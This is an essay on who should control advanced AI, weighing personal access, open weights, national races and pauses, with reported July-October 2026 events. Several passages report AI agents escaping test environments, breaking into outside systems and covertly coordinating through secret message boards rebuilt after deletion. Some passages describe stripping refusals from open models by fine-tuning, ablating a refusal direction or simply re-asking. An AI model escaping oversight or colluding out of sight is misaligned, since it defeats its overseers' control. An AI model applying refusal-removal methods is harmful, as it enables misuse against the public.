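# Who should control advanced AI: the cases for personal access, a national race, security lockdown and a development pause

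## What it means to own, use or control an AI model

The debate over control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about who may build, own, use and stop the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build such models, and several hope to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether to give this technology to everyone, have a trusted country reach it first, confine it to vetted users, or keep anyone from building it until someone can show how to make it safe.

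Each of these proposals is about control, which includes several powers that different parties can hold. A chatbot subscriber can use a model but cannot change it. A company can own a model but rent nearly all the computers it runs on. A government without its own model can still block the sale of chips that a foreign company needs.

### Chips, training and weights

To build an AI model, developers gather an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and clean them. They then run the examples through a neural network, a program made of many connected calculating units. Whenever the network's output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. When training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model. They are stored as a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run.

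The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building a model into stages. Pre-training, the largest, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers who come later can spend less by using distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and so copy much of its ability.

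Inference means running the finished model. Computers use the model's weights to turn a user's request into an answer. Developers usually add other software around the model, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, but those in the surrounding software offer no protection once somebody runs the weights without it.

Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute is physical, expensive and hard to hide, and few firms supply it. At the end of 2025, chips designed by the American company Nvidia made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia does not manufacture these chips itself. TSMC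 makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and on fast memory that comes mostly from three suppliers.

Most of the finished chips belong to cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computers that Chinese firms rent abroad.

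OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the best-known AI developers, but they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The companies that rent out this hardware do not own the models, but the developers need someone to keep supplying it to run them.

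These developers do hold the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models to themselves and sell access. Meta and several Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their models. Governments act mainly on the supply of compute. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and, with several allies, of the machines that make them. Several governments also attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute.

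### The rights inside "control"

Researchers studying fisheries and forests faced similar confusion decades ago. Economists used "common property" for resources owned by a government, by a community or by nobody. To clear this up, Schlager and Ostrom split property into five rights in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992). Access is the right to enter a resource, and withdrawal is the right to take its products, such as fish. Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it. Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the management and exclusion rights.

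The first two rights, access and withdrawal, let a person act within rules, while the other three let a person make the rules or transfer the authority to make them. An Alaskan salmon fisher with a permit has access and withdrawal and may sell the permit, but a state commission decides how many permits exist. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, also have management, because they settle among themselves where each crew may set its net, but they cannot keep newcomers out. Newfoundland's cod fishers can exclude newcomers, since only locals may enter the lottery for fishing berths, but they cannot sell that authority. Lobster fishers in Mexico's Ascension Bay can sell their patches of seabed outright.

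Most of these people have counterparts in AI. A paying chatbot customer is like the Alaskan fisher, able to send requests and keep the answers under rules set by someone else. A developer that keeps its weights private is a full owner. A person who has downloaded a model is closest to the fishers of Jambudwip, because they can manage their own use of it but cannot exclude anyone else.

Unlike a fishing ground, a model's weights can be copied and held in many places at once, and much of the dispute over control depends on this difference. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, and can then impose two kinds of restriction. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users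 from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. Both are hard to enforce once the information is released, because the developer cannot take it back and anyone who has it can pass it on.

The list of rights needs some changes for AI. Access and withdrawal merge into a right to *use* a model. Management splits into a right to *modify* an existing model and a right to *decide what to train next*. The right to *exclude others* stays the same. The rights to *hold the weights* and to *stop or recall* a model already in use become important, though a fishery hardly needs them. Distillation makes these rights harder to separate, since a customer who may only use a model can still collect enough of its answers to train a partial copy.

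### One model, three kinds of release

Developers choose how many of these rights to grant. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the choices into six levels, from most closed to most open. A fully closed system never leaves the developer. In a staged release, the developer releases the system gradually, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months. Hosted access lets people use the model through a web page or app. Access through an API, a connection that lets other programs send requests, gives outsiders more room to build and study. Next come downloadable models, and then fully open ones, which are published with their training data and code. At the middle levels, the developer can also choose between admitting the public and admitting only approved users.

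A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the training data or the training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that a closed model can become open at any time, but that this cannot be reversed.

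Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Both a bank trying to repair its own systems and a criminal trying to break into them want the model.

If the company sells the model as a paid service, the bank and the criminal can both open accounts. Their requests go to servers that the company runs or rents, where filters check the requests and the model's answers. The company can keep records, limit the number of requests, refuse some kinds of work and close accounts. It may let the bank adjust the model without handing over the weights. If the criminal finds a way round the filters, the company can patch the model for every customer at once, or withdraw it.

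With a vetted list, the servers and filters can stay the same, but the rule for who gets access changes. The bank has to show who it is and what it wants the model for, and the criminal should fail that check. Since the company knows its users, it can loosen the filters for them, so the bank may get more out of the model than an ordinary customer would. Whoever writes the list decides which banks get the better defence. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies, rather than the company, could set the standards.

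If the company publishes the weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines without showing its code to outsiders, retrain the model on its own software, and keep it even if the company closes. The criminal can do all this too, and can train away the model's refusals. Nobody at the company sees how either of them uses the model. The company may later publish a safer version, but the old one will still be available and people can choose not to switch.

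| Right | Paid service | Vetted list | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Customers, under the developer's rules | People on the list | Anyone with enough compute |
| Modify it | Developer; customers within limits | Developer; listed users within limits | Anyone with a copy and enough compute |
| Hold the weights | Developer | Developer | Anyone |
| Exclude others | Developer | Whoever writes the list | Nobody |
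| Decide what to train next | Developer | Developer | Developer; others can build on their copies |
| Stop or recall it | Developer | Developer | Nobody |

Governments can change the first two columns by law because they can give orders to a company. They can do much less by law about the third column. A licence may forbid criminal use of a downloaded model but leave the developer with no practical way to enforce the ban.

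Fewer people can use open-weight models fully than the phrase "anyone with enough compute" suggests. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest ones takes substantial compute and expertise, so at the frontier they expect the added risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Ordinary people also benefit less because of this barrier. Many would have to rent the machines and depend on a cloud company that can refuse to serve them.

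Shevlane also questions whether letting people download a model is a way of sharing power. A person who gets the weights gains the freedom to use the model, but no say over how anyone else uses it or how the developer designs it. This is correct, and the table shows that the developer still chooses its own next model at every rung of the ladder. Still, a freedom that nobody can revoke has some value to a person who distrusts whoever could otherwise revoke it.

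### Four dangers

The disputants differ over who should hold these rights largely because they fear different things.

**Misuse** is harm that people cause by using an AI system for an attack or a crime, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. It grows as more people can use a capable model and remove its safeguards.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people cannot stop them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, an early and limited sign of the problem. Loss of control has more to do with who may decide what to train next than with who has access. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model increases it. If they are right,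 keeping weights private offers little protection against it.

**Domination by a rival state** would occur if a hostile government obtained much stronger AI than its opponents and used it to coerce them. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that authoritarian states could end up with stronger models than American ones. A rival can obtain such models by training its own, by stealing weights or by distillation.

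**Concentration of power** occurs when a few people use control of AI to escape the checks that others have on them. Solaiman listed it in 2023 among the most prominent arguments for wider access, since few organisations have the data and computers to build such systems. The chip figures above suggest that the concern still applies.

Solaiman treats the tension between this last danger and misuse as central to every decision about release. A developer can shut out criminals only if it keeps the right to exclude users.

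### The manifestos of July 2026

In two weeks of July 2026, leaders and employees of the main AI companies published competing plans on these questions, which Axios mapped in *AI's manifesto war*. On July 14 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models before release. On July 24 Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the case for open models and rallied other companies behind a letter supporting them. Amodei answered on July 27 with a call for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, though not for a ban on open weights. The next day Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for giving the public "personal superintelligence", and more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for international tools to slow development if AI begins to advance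 beyond human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells closed models, backed investment in open ones and wanted the government to control any slowdown.

The timing was partly due to the break-ins and to a Chinese model called Kimi K3, which had just reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download.

Axios framed the central question as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. That describes the disagreement over use and exclusion well enough, but it fits the petition less well, because the signers were asking about how fast companies train new models, regardless of who uses them. Huang and Amodei fall on different sides of Axios' question, yet both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Huang would do this by spreading American open models, and Amodei by restricting what China can buy or copy. None of the plans Axios mapped would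 stop development outright, as supporters of a pause want.

Personal access would give each person the right to use and adapt their own AI and, in its open-weight form, to hold the weights. Its supporters most fear concentration of power. Supporters of a national race fear domination by a rival state, so they want a trusted country or alliance to decide what to train next and to keep rivals from getting chips and weights. Under a security lockdown, a few well-guarded organisations would hold the most dangerous weights and only vetted people would use them, chiefly to prevent misuse. A development pause would suspend everyone's right to train more advanced models until stated conditions are met. Its supporters most fear loss of control.

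## Personal access: the case for giving everyone advanced AI

The best-known advocate of personal access is Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta. His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, describes an AI that knows its users well and helps them reach their own goals. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

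In July 2026 Zuckerberg made the case again in The Wall Street Journal. His central question, quoted in Battelle's *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026), was whether AI will be restricted to a few institutions or become "a tool that empowers everyone". Two weeks later Meta published a 6,500-word version, *The Future is for Everyone*, which contains the fullest statement of the position.

OpenAI's leaders make a more cautious case for personal access. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which NDTV reported as *Built to benefit everyone*, sets the goal of giving every person on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking work that people do. It also calls for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published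 in November 2026, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Zuckerberg, by contrast, warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is more selective about what to spread. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised and democratic acceleration. He wants to speed up technology in general but favour the kinds that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software.

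### The argument in premises

Zuckerberg's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. People disagree about what makes a good life, so no small group and no single AI can direct superintelligence well on everyone's behalf.
2. Progress comes mostly from many people trying out their own ideas.
3. When many people hold power, they check one another and the institutions above them.
4. Concentrated power has a bad record, even when its holders meant well.

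Zuckerberg concludes that developers should give everyone superintelligence and align each agent with its own user. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and aligning it means making it pursue the intended goals.) He believes most laboratories instead use alignment to enforce one central set of values.

It is hard to deny that people disagree about the good life, and a single system that served everyone would have to favour some people's values over others'. But individual choices also conflict. If two neighbours claim the same strip of land, each can send an agent to argue the case, but somebody still has to decide it. Societies use courts and elections to settle such conflicts. Zuckerberg accepts the need for common rules, since Meta's August essay allows for "legal and safety boundaries" on what agents may do. Someone must draw those boundaries for everybody. Disagreement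 about the good life is a reason to leave people a wide range of choice within them, but it doesn't show who should draw them.

To support the premise about inventors, Zuckerberg cites the Wright brothers' bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and a youth building computers in a garage. These examples are hand-picked, and the apprentice, Michael Faraday, did that work as a salaried employee of the Royal Institution in London, using its laboratory. A case from August 2026 is more useful. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that an Anthropic employee with no formal mathematical training asked an unreleased model to work on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and the model made substantial progress. An amateur could do this, but only by working at the company that had the model. That is a good reason to let outsiders use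 the best models, but a weaker reason to give them the weights, since the employee only needed to send requests.

Concentrated power has a poor historical record, and AI might help a small group seize a government. Yet democracies let only a few people control their most destructive weapons, and try to restrain those people by law. Zuckerberg does not object to that. He wants police and armed forces to stay better equipped than criminals, and even he would give the government early access to partly trained versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems before the public release.

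### Do many holders of power check one another?

Zuckerberg defends this premise with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that a lone owner of superhuman computer security skill could break into almost anything, while widespread skill would let everyone repair their systems.

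The lawyer example works because courts make opponents check each other. Both sides follow the same procedure and hear each other's case, and a judge decides. Computer security has no judge, and an attacker needs only one hole while a defender must close them all, though defenders can send a repair to every user once it is written. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used openly available models to patch its systems after a security incident in 2026. An OpenAI agent that had got out of a test had already broken in by the time the open models helped with the repair.

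The premise is weakest for biological weapons. Someone who releases a dangerous virus does not need to defeat anyone else's AI agent, and a vaccine takes time to test, make and deliver. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how this would handle harms that society cannot learn to handle by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is right, because if the first harmful example is a pandemic, it will be too late to change course.

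Buterin's proposal deals with this better because it does not assume that spreading every capability helps defenders as much as attackers. He would strengthen the defences first. He also doubts that a world of many competing AIs would stay balanced, having seen Ethereum's developers work for years to stop any one program or group from dominating their network. Although he is a prominent advocate of decentralised technology, his sequel, *d/acc: one year later*, proposed making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm and building a worldwide "soft pause" into computer hardware, according to Coinlive's summary.

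Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. Once AI can do the research that produces the next, stronger AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else while running on a small part of the world's computers. Suppose one system holds a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *k* times as much work from each unit as everyone else does. It outweighs all the others together when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 100, just under 1% of the world's compute is enough. A company with a quarter of the world's compute, roughly Google's share, would only need to get a little more than three times as much work from each unit.

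Zuckerberg says laboratories and cloud companies should build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But he also says a laboratory that holds back from self-improvement will fall behind. If so, each company would have a reason to move compute away from its users whenever it feared a rival was doing the same. Keeping the majority for users would require a binding agreement and a way to check compliance, and Zuckerberg proposes neither. He asks only that laboratories monitor self-improving systems and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

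He also argues that people will not trust agents that act against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. This assumes that users would notice the failures that matter. Ella Markianos, who also writes for Platformer, reports that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate their way out of a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted the first ones. If agents can do this inside a company whose staff study them, ordinary users are unlikely to notice similar behaviour.

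### What Meta would hand over

Meta promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more compute would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which Zuckerberg says will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that he gave no parameters for the auction. An auction measures value by what people will pay. If a parent would pay $20 for an hour of computing on a child's rare disease and a trading firm would pay $2,000, the firm gets the hour, even though the parent may care about it far more.

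Users get the right to use a model and some freedom to shape how their own agent behaves. Meta keeps the computers and decides what to train next and whom to exclude. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power". A user who dislikes the next version can complain or leave, but can't veto it.

Meta offers two safeguards. The first is a private mode in which not even Meta could read what a person tells their agent. This would protect users from surveillance by the company or a government, which few rival plans offer. But it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's proposal that laboratories help the police identify people who misuse their systems, because Meta could not report misuse in conversations it cannot read. The second safeguard is that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each model against them. But Zuckerberg controls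 the company, so the directors who would restrain him depend on his votes for their seats.

Open models would give people more than this, and Meta used to publish them. Anyone could download its Llama models, which first appeared in 2023. The company then changed direction, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) describe in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg had already warned that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read as a sign of retreat. In August 2026 he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", so its newer models had evidently stayed closed until then. He did not say which models he meant, so the promise does not oblige Meta to publish the weights of Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. Reviewers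 rated Muse Wonder among the most capable models, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*.

Battelle would prefer that people own their AI as they own a car or a computer, or else that AI be a public good, like roads and water. Either arrangement would give the public more of the rights than Meta's plan does, but neither would settle how much computing power each person gets.

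### Equal models and unequal compute

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. One person's single agent, running day and night, would need about 100 years to work the same 880,000 hours.

The comparison is rough. Agents that work in parallel repeat some of each other's work, so a single agent might need fewer hours. It might also never find the answer, since the 10,000 could try many approaches at once and build on whatever worked. Still, halving such a wide gap would change little. Although the individual and the company have the same model, the company gets its answer the same week.

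How much unequal computing power matters depends on the task. In a dispute over a rental deposit, a good agent might find every relevant law and fact within a few hours, so a landlord who ran 10,000 agents would gain almost nothing more. Equal access to the model would come close to making the two sides equal, as Zuckerberg's lawyer example predicts. But in a search for a new drug, a weakness in a widely used program or a profitable trade, more computing power keeps producing more results, and the first side to find something may get all the benefit, so the side with more computing power has the advantage.

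Ten thousand users with one agent each could match OpenAI's 88 hours if they agreed on a goal and shared their results. Volunteers who maintain free software already cooperate like this, and computer security suits it well because everyone benefits when a flaw is fixed. But the users would first have to find and persuade each other, whereas a company can assign 10,000 agents to a problem with one decision. Yank-Jacobs finds it ironic that Meta champions decentralisation when it is one of the five companies that own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Giving everyone access to a model would reduce differences in skill between people much more than it would reduce the gap between people and such companies.

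### Bargaining power without labour

Ordinary people have had power over institutions partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025, that advanced AI could end this dependence. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which a government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's schooling and ignore their demands because its income does not depend on them. Drago and Laine expect companies and states that can get their work done by AI to have similarly weak reasons to invest in people. Giving a worker a personal agent would not restore the lost leverage if the employer has thousands of equally good agents and no longer needs the worker.

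Zuckerberg replies that people will become more capable at least as fast as machines take over their present work. He expects many more companies with fewer employees each, some run by one person with a team of agents. He adds that compute will always be finite, so it will make sense to use it for valuable inventions and leave many existing jobs to people.

The last point is an example of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But the argument is stronger for employment than for wages. If an agent can do an accountant's work for $5 an hour in computing costs, employers have little reason to pay an accountant much more than that, and that cost will fall as computing gets cheaper. The hope about small companies has a related problem. When everyone has the same agent, it gives nobody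 an edge, and profits go to those who own whatever is still scarce, such as compute, land or a large customer base.

Drago and Laine's remedies include wide access to AI that makes people more productive and that they control themselves, along with technical defences against catastrophe and stronger democratic institutions. They disagree with Zuckerberg mostly over whether access is enough. People would still have their votes if their labour lost its value, but they would have to use them before the institutions that count those votes no longer depended on people.

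### The charge of self-interest

Many readers took the August essay as an advertisement. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future the essay envisions as "primarily good for Meta". Newton called the essay "self-serving" and went through its proposals one by one. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta, which is building them. Export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese rivals in open models. Looser rules on training data would help it in court against the writers and artists who are suing it, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from its competitors' models. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Meta* (2026), argued two months before Muse Wonder that Meta lacked a powerful closed model only because it "failed to build a competitive one".

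OpenAI is open to a similar charge. It published its plan for broad benefit when it announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the companies whose closed models Zuckerberg attacks. Nearly everyone who writes about this has something at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't prove them false.

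Parts of Zuckerberg's case are sound whatever his motives. No single set of values can suit everyone. He is also right that it is dangerous for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for its own use, because customers and rivals then cannot scrutinize them. Newton, despite his scorn, agrees that concentrated AI power is "terrifying".

But neither point depends on the AI being superintelligent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment", and called for "controllable AI tools" instead. People could have wide access to such tools without anyone building anything much stronger.

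The case does depend on trusting Meta over what users will get. The company could shrink the free tier, change the auction or withdraw the private mode, and it has changed its position on open models before. Anyone who wanted protection against such changes would need their own copy of the weights.

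## Open weights: what changes when anyone can download a model

Nobody can take back a copy of a model's weights, and this makes open weights the most disputed form of personal access.

### What happens after the upload

To publish a model, a developer uploads its weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, where they are easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. At half a byte per weight, as in many compressed models, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

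Running K3 is harder than downloading it. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least 18 of them to hold its weights. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Someone with a gaming computer has to use a smaller model, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match a frontier model's performance within a year.

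Anyone who downloads a model can change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. If the examples show the model answering harmful requests, it stops refusing them. Users can also remove refusals without training. Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each one a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal. Erasing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A customer of a closed model cannot make this edit because the developer never exposes the model's internal activity.

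Often that much effort is unnecessary. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

The developer cannot see any of this happen. If it later deletes the files from the public site, the downloaded copies still work.

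### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and promised to release the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The model ranked first for building web pages on Arena, where people vote on models' work. Within three days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The shortage helps explain why a company would give away its best product, because once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines and spread its use.

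Officials in Washington soon suggested they might crack down on Chinese AI. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction foreign companies that "steal" from American ones through distillation. Some in Washington claimed that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

Distillation takes less compute than training from scratch because the student model learns from worked solutions, ideally with the reasoning behind them, instead of finding them by trial and error. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba was behind the largest distillation operation against Anthropic so far. The claim about K3 is more doubtful, since Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks and was offline for part of that time.

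On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models cheaply, preserve competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they add that closed models can also fail or be open to abuse in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signers want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want legal action only against its unlawful forms.

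Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. It had 77 signers at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by August 2, by Willison's count. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a company's position tends to follow its business. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, whereas free models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret, since its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, had just warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

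In his reply, which Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei separates two fears. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. In his view, this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse and badly aligned models. He thinks open weights may make this danger worse, but that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out attacks.

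Amodei therefore opposes a ban and wants action on chips and distillation, along with mandatory testing. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not past them. The tests would check every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He accepts that they would work only if China took part.

Two days later the technology blog Techdirt published a rebuttal, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose full title ends "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Masnick (2026) argues that distillation is a form of learning, not theft. He finds Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because the company trained on other people's writing and paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as the free operating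 system Linux did for the internet, and thinks American restrictions would ensure that the world builds on foreign models.

Masnick's title overstates things, since Amodei would let anyone publish a model that passed the tests. But if open models stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, as Amodei himself says, stopping distillation would make them weaker. The tests would also be harder on open models than on closed ones. When a closed model fails, its developer can add filters to the service and try again, but the developer of an open model would have to make the weights themselves safer or not publish them. For the most capable open models, mandatory testing could have much the same effect as a ban. That would be fair if the danger is real, but supporters of testing should admit it could happen.

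By autumn the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, a move China's commerce ministry called an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Anthropic acted on its own against distillation by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

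### How dangerous are the models people can download?

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make them as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on exercises that involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

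This was the right thing to test, because an open model's risk depends on the worst version users can make. But the result does not apply to later models. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, already scored above o3. Comparing each new model with existing open ones also lets developers reach a very dangerous model through a series of small increases in danger, none of which looks reckless.

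Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats and training several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier protections, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. However, the models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

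Filtering the training data is the most promising protection so far for open models, because it doesn't rely on refusals that someone could remove. But K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed. Hacking would also be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

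The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, has examined the safeguards of recent Chinese open models. In July 2026 tests, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

The American and British institutes then tested K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

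The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The network had a planted way in and nobody defending it, so K3 might fail against a well-run company.

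K3 was therefore well short of the frontier at hacking, regardless of how it ranked at building web pages. But the testers had switched off the safeguards that paying customers of the closed models would face, while K3's safeguards were on and did not stop the testers. For a criminal choosing between K3 and a closed service, the practical gap would be smaller than the gap in scores.

Open models have kept improving. The Firefox browser's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and that code shows a careful reader where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Z.ai had seen some risk and held back the weights for two weeks to test the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

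### What Hugging Face used an open model for

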